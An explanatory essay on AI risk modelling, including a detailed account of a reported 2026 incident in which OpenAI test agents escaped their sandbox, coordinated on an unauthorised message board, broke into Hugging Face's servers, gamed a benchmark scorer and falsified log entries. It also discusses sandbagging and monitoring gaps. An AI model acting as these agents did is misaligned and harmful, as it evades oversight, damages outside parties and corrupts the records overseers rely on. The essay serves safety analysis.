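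This process is slow and expensive. One scenario needed 50 estimates from each expert in each round, covering ten factors at five levels of ability. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's post summarising the project, reports that this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five imaginary specialists.

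This conversion from scores to probabilities is the weakest step in the method. In the discussion under the post, the SaferAI team say that relying on two benchmarks is probably the approach's main limitation. The benchmark puzzles don't change while the AI works on them, but a company's staff may notice an intruder and respond. The researchers also use the scores to estimate steps that depend on tricking an employee, which neither benchmark tests. Some of the experts complained that a task had little to do with the step they had to estimate.

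The experts also made mistakes. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without looking at the baseline. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks, as though the AI's capability made no difference.

The test scores can be too low, either because testers don't know how to get the best out of a system or because the system deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues write that this would make every risk model based on the scores underestimate the risk at once, and that the chance of it would outweigh any other uncertainty in the calculation. This is a common-cause failure in the risk assessment. More experts and better simulations wouldn't help if a system had learned to hide its abilities.

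The curve also ends at the benchmark's hardest task, so once an AI can solve every task, a more capable successor gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk. Researchers can switch to harder benchmarks, but then they have to question the experts again.

### Ransomware against small companies

In the scenario that human experts estimated, attackers lock a small company's data, threaten to publish it and demand a ransom. The attackers are in the middle of a five-level scale from hobbyists to the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. These nine considered three situations: no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The late-2025 level corresponded to solving 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

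To combine the answers, a computer fits a curve to each estimate and repeatedly draws a value from every curve, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average of the curve is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6.

If the lowest value is 10, the most likely 20 and the highest 120, the average is 35. The high maximum pulls the average well above the most likely value.

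Each run of the simulation uses only one expert's estimates. This matters because an expert who expects AI to attract more attackers may also expect it to increase the damage from each attack. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double both, while another thinks it will change neither. The first expert's estimates quadruple the total damage and the second's leave it unchanged, so the average is 2.5 times the original total. If the simulation mixed their estimates at random, the average would be only 2.25 times, and in about half the runs just one factor would double, which neither expert expects.

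Expected damage and uncertainty both rose at each level of AI ability. The average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes, because a small number of very bad ones accounted for much of the expected damage. Human experts expected far larger increases than simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

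The human experts also disagreed with one another. One would expect experts to give wider ranges when their answers are further from the group's average. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between the two for each expert, where 1 would mean that the ranges widened perfectly in step with the distance. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were evidently very sure of opinions that nobody else held, though they may have been right and the group wrong.

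In the step-by-step breakdown, attackers without AI are more likely to fail at gaining higher access rights inside a company's network than at moving from one machine to another. With the AI of late 2025, they are more likely to fail at moving between machines. A company that chose its defences from records of earlier attacks might therefore focus on the wrong step.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the risk fell. The simulated experts suggested that current tools could hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to how the averages are calculated. With the formula above, a baseline with a most likely value of 20 and a range from 10 to 120 has an average of 35. If a simulated expert thinks AI makes things slightly worse and raises the most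 likely value to 22, but gives a range of only 15 to 30, the average still falls to about 22. This example supports Murray and colleagues' advice against using any of their exact figures to make decisions.

### Asking for the total instead

In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, Fabien asks why the researchers don't simply show experts an AI system and ask how much damage it will do in a year. An expert can account for the fact that profitable attacks attract more criminals and that heavy losses make companies improve their defences. In the models, the number of attackers doesn't depend on their chance of success, and defences stay the same however capable AI becomes.

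In the table's invented example, the damage would rise from $144 million to $240 million if the higher success rate attracted 200 attackers instead of 120. If companies then improved their defences until the chance of success was back at 5%, the damage would fall to $150 million. The two omissions nearly cancel out in this case, but they may not in others.

The SaferAI team reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who are asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind. They also want to know where the risk comes from. Fabien answers that experts who agree about the parts but disagree about the total must disagree about how the parts fit together, and that organisers hide this disagreement if they choose the structure themselves. The team admit they don't know whether asking narrow questions still improves accuracy once the answers are combined. They would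 like to collect both kinds of estimate and use one to check the other, but haven't had the time or money.

Fabien seems right about the total. Careful estimates of a model's parts can't make it accurate if it omits how attackers and defenders react. But even an accurate total gives little help to a defender deciding which part of a network to protect. A model can also include some of these reactions. For example, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, divides the risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to act and the resulting damage, which at least makes the experts think about motives.

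### Thresholds and bands

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares SaferAI's method with one for setting limits on risk. Both use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which things affect the probability of which others, so that evidence about one can change the estimates for the rest. Each of SaferAI's networks follows the steps of one type of attack. In the other method, from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a network represents the wider system, including defences, and is used to estimate the probability that a threat crosses a limit agreed in advance. Crossing the limit could trigger a compulsory audit or a pause in the AI's release.

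A regulator might prefer this approach because it shows whether a risk exceeds a set limit, which is what the regulator has to decide. If the limit were a 5% chance of more than $1 billion of damage, the regulator wouldn't need to know whether the true figure was 8% or 20%, since both exceed it. But the networks quickly become hard to fill in. A yes-or-no event with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 8 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so, like fault trees, they have difficulty representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

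Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the probabilistic risk assessment used for nuclear plants into a framework called PRA for AI. An assessor works through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor asks what harm could follow, and traces the pathway both forwards from the AI and backwards from the harm. This makes it harder to overlook an unfamiliar danger than choosing a few typical attacks would. Murray and colleagues say the framework could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

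The framework gives bands instead of exact probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, it suggests this formula for the likelihood of a harmful scenario:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse).

The assessor puts the result in a band of likelihood and the damage in a band of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic. Together, the two bands give one of ten levels of risk. The bands span orders of magnitude, so they reflect the uncertainty of a guess better than a precise figure such as 7.3% would.

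Bands don't remove the uncertainty. If an assessor knew only that each of the three probabilities lay between 1% and 10%, their product could be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand. A regulator would probably accept the lower figure for a global catastrophe and reject the higher one. Bands can also exaggerate small differences, because two nearly equal risks may fall on opposite sides of a boundary.

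### What the workshop left unsolved

Jackson and colleagues base their list of open problems partly on a workshop with 22 experts. People who developed each of the three methods helped write the paper, so it isn't an outside review, but they are frank about the difficulties.

The most serious problem is validation. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but catastrophes caused by AI have no such record, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the model. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of the damage vary widely, and victims often don't report attacks. SaferAI hasn't yet compared its models with real incidents. The comparison will also get harder once most attackers use AI in ways outsiders can't detect, because there will be no clear baseline of recent attacks made without AI.

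The workshop's participants suggested partial checks. Researchers can vary an uncertain input to see whether the result changes much. They can also test single steps by experiment, for instance by comparing how far novices with and without access to an AI get with a task. Such an experiment could correct one number in a model, but it could not show that the model includes the right steps.

These models also cover only the scenarios that modellers choose to include, so the total risk is best understood as a lower bound. That may be good enough for comparing defences, but a regulator who wants to know whether a system is safe needs an upper bound, because a low total could just mean that the modellers left out a dangerous scenario.

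Most models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and estimating how each pair is related would add many more guesses. The workshop therefore favoured several simple models over one elaborate one. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but still show that the same defence would reduce it most.

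When AI systems simulate experts to estimate how dangerous AI systems are, their errors may be related to the properties they are assessing. A future system might even recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. The participants still wanted researchers to study the idea, since few people understand both AI and the field in which it could do harm.

The paper gives loss of control the least attention and covers only some forms of it. According to the paper, there are no past cases from which to map the possibilities, and no counterpart to MITRE ATT&CK that would give researchers a shared list of steps. Experts modeling ransomware can assume that the criminals want money and use methods investigators have seen before, but for an AI that escapes control, they would also have to guess its aim and methods.

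### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its provisions on these risks are for developers of the most advanced models, who have extra duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. The Code asks companies that sign it to estimate systemic risks and, under Measure 3.3, to model them, which means working out how a hazard could lead to harm.

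The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues say there is no consensus on what they are. A developer could choose detailed simulations, broad bands or a written scenario, and an official who found the work inadequate would have no agreed standard to compare it with. The lack of a standard matters most for loss of control and least for cyberattacks, where SaferAI has at least published a worked example.

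### An event that has never happened

Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of accidents that had never happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study that used fault trees and event trees to estimate the risk of a severe reactor accident. Critics attacked the study, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the huge failures regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such faults.

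Analysts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened if its parts have happened before. For example, valves stick and pumps fail often enough for engineers to count. Some parts of an AI catastrophe could become countable too, such as a monitor missing a system's misbehaviour or a system getting out of its test environment. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provide some evidence about how often these failures happen.

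There is no comparable evidence about whether AI systems could take power from all of humanity, or whether people could get it back. Experts could still give a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, and a computer could turn them into a smooth curve, but the answers would be personal estimates like Carlsmith's. Asking nine people shows how much they disagree and may cancel out some individual quirks, but it doesn't supply the missing observations.

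The absence of a catastrophe so far puts only a weak upper limit on the risk, because AI systems that can carry out long tasks on their own are only a few years old and the risk is unlikely to stay constant while they improve. Murray and colleagues mention that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. If the annual risk *p* stays constant, the chance of *n* years without an event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest annual risk that leaves a 5% chance of 50 years without an event is about 6%, but for three years it is 63%.

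Two features of the cyber models also don't carry over. They measure how much risk AI adds to a baseline without AI, but loss of control over AI can't happen in that baseline. They also estimate average damage per year, which can be misleading when rare, extreme events cause most of the harm, and nearly all existential risk comes from such events. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 attacks cost $100,000 and the other costs $1 billion. The true average is $1.1 million, but a researcher with records of 200 attacks would have an 82% chance of seeing no $1 billion attack, and would then put the average at $100,000. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind, and recommend modelling extreme events separately.

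According to the paper on the method, it should still work for loss of control, provided that researchers test it further. But in the discussion under the post, the SaferAI team write that they are taking a very different, more qualitative approach to that risk. This seems sensible, because they could use numbers for the early steps that experiments and incidents can inform, and describe the later ones in words without implying the same precision.

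Touzet and colleagues also found that none of the five industries they studied, which include nuclear power, aviation and submarine operations, relies on probabilities alone. For events that would be unacceptable, these industries also require firm guarantees that a design meets certain safety conditions. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees because they don't fully understand how their systems work.

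## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 traced through machines and organisations

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. An agent here is a running copy of an AI model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a command line. The attack came nowhere near an existential catastrophe, but the logs, alarms and staff decisions from it show how far investigators can trace a real failure of this kind.

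Most of the evidence comes from two accounts that appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report on its own systems and decisions. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI that may be misaligned. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they covered and could remove confidential details from their report. They didn't examine how OpenAI had trained the models, how good its safeguards were or how it handled the incident, so we have only the company's own account of those subjects.

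### From a missing file to a break-in

In May OpenAI was training research models that it didn't plan to release. On 8 May one agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files, but OpenAI had blocked its internet access, unintentionally making the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way round the block, and tried and failed to get online through a shared server that supplied the agents with software. Four days later an agent that needed a different file left a note on this server asking whether any other agent had it. OpenAI intended most of its agents to work in isolation, but others found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May some agents had also used the server to get online.

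The same thing happened during ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests how well AI can break into software. In each task, the agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and prove it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure everything the models could do. On 26 June agents in one test gained administrator control of the shared server. By 4 July their traffic was so heavy that the server stopped working. Security staff discovered the takeover the next day, took the server offline, closed the route the agents had used and built a replacement. This erased the message board as a side effect.

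OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were online again by the next day and soon set up a new message board. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main board. By 13 July they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

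On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and posted them on the board. The break-in began early on Saturday 11 July. The agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers less than twelve hours after they first saw its internal data. About 700 agents took part, running commands on 41 servers and downloading four private collections of source code. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

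### Who noticed, and when

One team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the shared server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, the leaders responding to the takeover didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

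Axios concludes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. To judge whether the decision on 27 June was careless, we would also need to know how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself, using software in which AI sorts security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that staff then wanted AI to help them reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, but the requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff had to run a freely downloadable model on Hugging Face's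 own machines instead. OpenAI had switched off similar filters for the agents behind the attack, which it was testing. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible.

On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later an alarm alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on internal accounts. By then, agents were taking over part of the company's research network. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. The companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

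Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release". In August, the company said it had never intended to release that model. OpenAI has also said that Astra, its next model, wasn't involved. The August report adds that a different model from Astra's family took part in the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

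Shutting everything down took more than a week. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym tests soon after the alarm on 19 July, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the research model's family. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. It then found one more version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI's staff had to find every version in use before they could shut them all down, whereas people who propose switching off a dangerous AI often seem to imagine a single button. The company is now building tools that can stop a whole class of tests at once.

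### What the agents were after

Models of this kind write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. This reasoning is the best available evidence of what the agents were trying to do, though it may not include everything that influenced them.

OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that the scorer would check *how* they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version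 of the test had no such check, so any of these agents could have submitted its flag and passed without the break-in.

The two explanations overlap. Wijk and colleagues had an AI label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it chose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and getting solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check the labels carefully. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, although copies of it had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

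Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of all tasks (198 of 898) but 93% of those discussed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, or about 270 to 360, which is more than the 198 that no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models had passed some impossible tasks by cheating, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted.

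Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, and others that they had nobody to tell. A reporting channel might have helped, but the agents that considered alerting someone didn't look for one.

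The agents also gained access and collected credentials that they had no immediate use for, as instrumental convergence would predict, but some ended their own runs to get information for the others.

### Who controlled what

A list of events like this doesn't explain why nobody stopped the agents sooner. One way to find out is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). It treats an accident as a failure of control, not only a chain of broken parts. An analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets.

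The analyst then considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. A driver, for example, might not brake at all, might brake on ice and skid, might brake too late, or might release the brake too soon or hold it too long. Finally, the analyst asks why a controller might do any of these things. Often it is because the controller has a false picture of the situation. Engineers mainly use STPA on systems that haven't yet failed, and Leveson has a related method, CAST, for investigating accidents, but considering these four ways is useful in both cases.

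The table applies them to the attack. Its middle column contains what OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues established, and the last column is inference.

| Part of the system | What the reports establish | Likely control problem |
|---|---|---|
| Training incentives | Training sometimes rewarded cheating and getting round technical limits, and agents did more of both as one training run went on | Wrong action: the rewards encouraged what the agents did in July |
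| Test design | Some tasks were impossible, and many agents could work for days | Action continued too long: agents kept going after honest work had become pointless |
| Infrastructure | Agents in separate tests shared a server that could reach the internet | Missing action: no independent barrier held once agents had got past the server |
| Monitoring | OpenAI mostly monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, not of agents in research tests | Missing feedback: staff learned of the agents' plans too late |
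| Staff decisions | On-call staff let a test continue on 27 June, and OpenAI restarted tests on 7 July | Missing action, then a pause that ended too soon |
| Outside company | Hugging Face detected the break-in and cut off access by 13 July | Possibly a late action, since the attack took place over a weekend |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face went public on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Late feedback: neither company knew that the other had half of the evidence |

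The entry for Hugging Face is the least certain. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests but doesn't prove that they had been slower at weekends. Other outsiders made the attack easier, including the users who exposed their credentials. The agents launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief as saying that the company's platform had remained secure.

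The most important feedback problem was inside OpenAI. By 5 July two groups of staff had seen the message board, but the leaders of the response didn't know about it. They treated the takeover as an intruder exploiting a hole in a server, so they closed the hole. Thousands of agents were about to start similar tests with the same reasons to look for another hole, and they found one within about two days of the rebuild. The repair might have been enough if the first hole had been the whole problem. The leaders' misunderstanding explains the short pause better than a lack of technical skill does.

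Another control that went wrong was in the test instructions, which told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they got the flag in any other way. OpenAI's scorer didn't enforce this rule, but the agents believed it would, and put enormous effort into making their cheating look legitimate. Without the warning, agents that were willing to cheat might have simply submitted their flags and stopped. OpenAI would then have got false test results, but Hugging Face might not have been attacked.

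OpenAI also estimates what other safeguards would have done. In preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been seven instead of 700. Seven agents might have achieved much less, but one agent was enough to find the credentials. OpenAI says that its present system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved the system after studying this attack, so we can't tell how well it would detect a different one.

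### Was it a normal accident?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily understand, which he calls interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department rarely spreads quickly to others. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and the accident at Three Mile Island was Perrow's starting point. He calls such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

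The attack on Hugging Face fits the first property well. OpenAI set up the shared server partly as a safety measure, so that agents could install software without contacting public websites directly. The agents used it to contact each other and to reach the internet. This is a clear example of Perrow's warning that safety devices can cause accidents by adding complexity. The attack also resembles a common-cause failure, because the same server undermined both the barriers between agents and the barrier between agents and the internet.

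Tight coupling describes only part of the accident. On 11 July the agents moved faster than people could easily follow, and hundreds of them changed direction within hours. But for more than six weeks before that, OpenAI's staff could have stopped the tests with little disruption. They did stop some on 5 July, without serious consequences. The accident was therefore avoidable in a way that Perrow's theory doesn't predict.

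The agents were also searching for weaknesses to combine, which makes an unlikely combination much more likely. Perrow's theory instead assumes that failures coincide by bad luck, as when a valve sticks on the same day an indicator light fails. OpenAI similarly attributes its agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

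Suppose OpenAI ran 20,000 agents (an invented total) and gave 22% of them a task that no model had solved. Those 4,400 agents would have a strong reason to look for another way. If each had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way to leave messages for others, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999⁴⁴⁰⁰, or about 99%. The others would then only need to find the messages. Agents had also built a message board in May, so it was hardly surprising that they came together in July.

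Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that AI researchers borrow another idea from safety engineering and look beyond the direct cause of a failure to contributing factors, such as a weak safety culture or pressure from competitors. These factors can make many different failures more likely without being a step in any one of them, so they are easy to miss in a chain or fault tree.

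They are also hard to document. OpenAI restarted its tests only two days after discovering the takeover. Commercial pressure could explain this, but so could an honest belief that the new server was safe. OpenAI searched millions of records for signs of misbehaviour by its models, and it names four patterns in their behaviour that contributed: cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Its report covers staff decisions in a few sentences, and doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the test continue or why the discovery in May went no further. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

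### Other incidents in 2026

Agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised ways to communicate. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of unauthorised message boards in incidents involving these agents. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI says incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

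Separate incidents can share an origin, such as the same contractor, the same mistake in setting up a test or similar training. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and neither their findings nor OpenAI's establish a link through a contractor or a particular mistake. The remedy depends heavily on the origin. If one contractor had set up several tests badly, it could correct them all in a few days. But if the behaviour comes from rewarding persistence and teamwork, which make AI more useful, any company that trains its models this way could have the same problem and would have a commercial reason to keep doing so.

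Finding out would require tracing the behaviour back through training. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed investigating whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies dealt with the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. OpenAI has already done some of this work on its own models, and found that the most serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one training run. An outsider would need similar access at several companies to compare them.

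### A scenario with the missing parts

The Hugging Face attack has a mechanism, companies, places to intervene and people who react, all of which critics say Bostrom's scenario lacks. We can trace it from a reward in training to a shared server, a decision by on-call staff and a break-in at another company, and at each point somebody could have acted differently. This weakens the claim that nobody can describe concretely how an AI system might escape its developer's control.

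It also weakens Mueller's example of the boat-racing game. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses such a game to illustrate the kind of cheating that led to the attack. The boat's cheating was visible on screen, but OpenAI discovered how much its model's cheating had increased during training only after the attack, when it searched old records.

People did react, as the critics expect, but mostly too late. Carlsmith hoped that smaller accidents would serve as warnings before a large one, but this works only if the people who see an accident understand it and tell somebody who can act. OpenAI now calls the attack a "warning shot", but its staff had already seen warnings in May, June and early July. After the last of these, they paused some tests, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the server. However, the leaders of the response didn't understand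 what the agents' communication meant, and agents were soon online again.

Investigators could trace the attack partly because the agents made little effort to hide from people. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive humans. A system planning a treacherous turn wouldn't leave such open evidence. Yet even these agents learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain false entries. All the false entries the researchers found were small, obvious tests. But investigators can't reconstruct an incident from logs that the AI has rewritten, so they might be unable to trace an attack by a more capable and more secretive system.

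The attack did not cause an existential catastrophe. Hugging Face shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, and it found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says that its customers' data and products were unaffected. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they stopped when people cut off their access and ended their runs. The attack is evidence that AI agents can escape a test environment, cooperate without permission and go unnoticed for days. It doesn't show whether they could keep control of anything once people knew about them and tried to take it back, or how a break-in at one company could lead to permanent harm to everyone.

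## The step from catastrophe to extinction

The Hugging Face attack ended with rebuilt machines and new credentials. A far worse event could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave humanity able to recover. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, but allows eventual recovery. Extinction would require everyone to die, including people in remote villages, and anyone who argues that AI could cause it has to explain how.

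### Survivors

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live far apart and in different circumstances, and that some could adapt even if today's institutions disappeared. For example, a farmer who grows her own food depends much less on a working power grid than an office worker in a large city.

A catastrophe can kill most of a population without wiping it out. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. Some people still survived. The review calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters in combination.

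It also cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has existed, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any year. Baum has cautioned that this record comes from people who didn't depend on modern supply chains. If deliveries of food and power stopped, cities would soon become uninhabitable. That is a good reason to expect more deaths from a given disaster than in the past, but a weaker reason to expect everybody to die, because the people who depend least on supply chains would lose the least.

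*No Place to Hide?* compares how well different parts of the world would withstand seven kinds of global disaster, including nuclear war, pandemics and large volcanic eruptions. Australia does well against the widest range, but no place is resilient against all seven. This does not mean that any one of them would cause extinction, which requires a single disaster that leaves no survivors anywhere. People on a remote island might starve after a volcanic eruption that blocked the sun, yet the same island might be the safest place in a pandemic.

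### Catastrophe and recovery as separate probabilities

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a conceptual preprint by Sienicki and Sienicki from October 2026, proposes a "pathway-and-barrier" approach. For each step from an AI-related hazard to an endpoint, an analyst asks what could cause it and what could prevent it. In the preprint's illustrative sequence, technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance and intervention fail, and then preservation or recovery fails.

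They express the split as a formula. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and let Q be the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment) if C happens. Then

existential risk through catastrophe = P(C) × (1 − Q).

Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate either quantity. Suppose P(C) is 10%. If Q is 99%, the existential risk through catastrophe is 0.10 × 0.01, or 0.1%. If Q is 80%, the risk is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. Two people who agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe can therefore disagree by a factor of 20 about the existential risk.

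When Q is high, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated risk. Lowering Q from 99% to 98% doubles the risk, while raising P(C) from 10% to 11% increases it by only a tenth. Nobody has the evidence to distinguish a 99% chance of avoiding the endpoints from a 98% chance.

Prevention and recovery may well fail together because, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. A government too disorganised to stop a dangerous AI might also be too disorganised to distribute food afterwards. Q therefore has to apply to a world in which prevention has already failed, which may be much less prepared than today's.

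Q also combines three endpoints. An analyst can't find it by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one, because the endpoints overlap heavily. Extinction, for example, would also end civilisation and human influence. Suppose that each endpoint has a 10% chance of following a catastrophe. Q is then 90% if the three always occur together and 70% if no two ever do. Multiplying the three 90% chances of avoidance gives 73%, which would be right only if the endpoints were independent.

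Surveys also often combine extinction with other outcomes. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that, of 2,778 AI researchers, 38% to 51% (depending on the wording of the question) gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing extinction or an equivalently bad outcome. We can't tell from this how many would give that chance to extinction alone.

The analyst has to separately add the risk from outcomes that don't involve a catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. If that risk were 0.9 percentage points, it would make up less than a third of the total when Q is 80%, but nine-tenths when Q is 99%. Someone who is confident that humanity would recover from almost any disaster should therefore worry proportionately more about the routes that don't involve one.

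### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, has looked directly at whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist there, led a team of three that published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. He describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

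The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. One convincing scenario would refute it. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and didn't count a global catastrophe or societal collapse as success. They examined three threats. The findings below come from Vermeer's article and from The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report.

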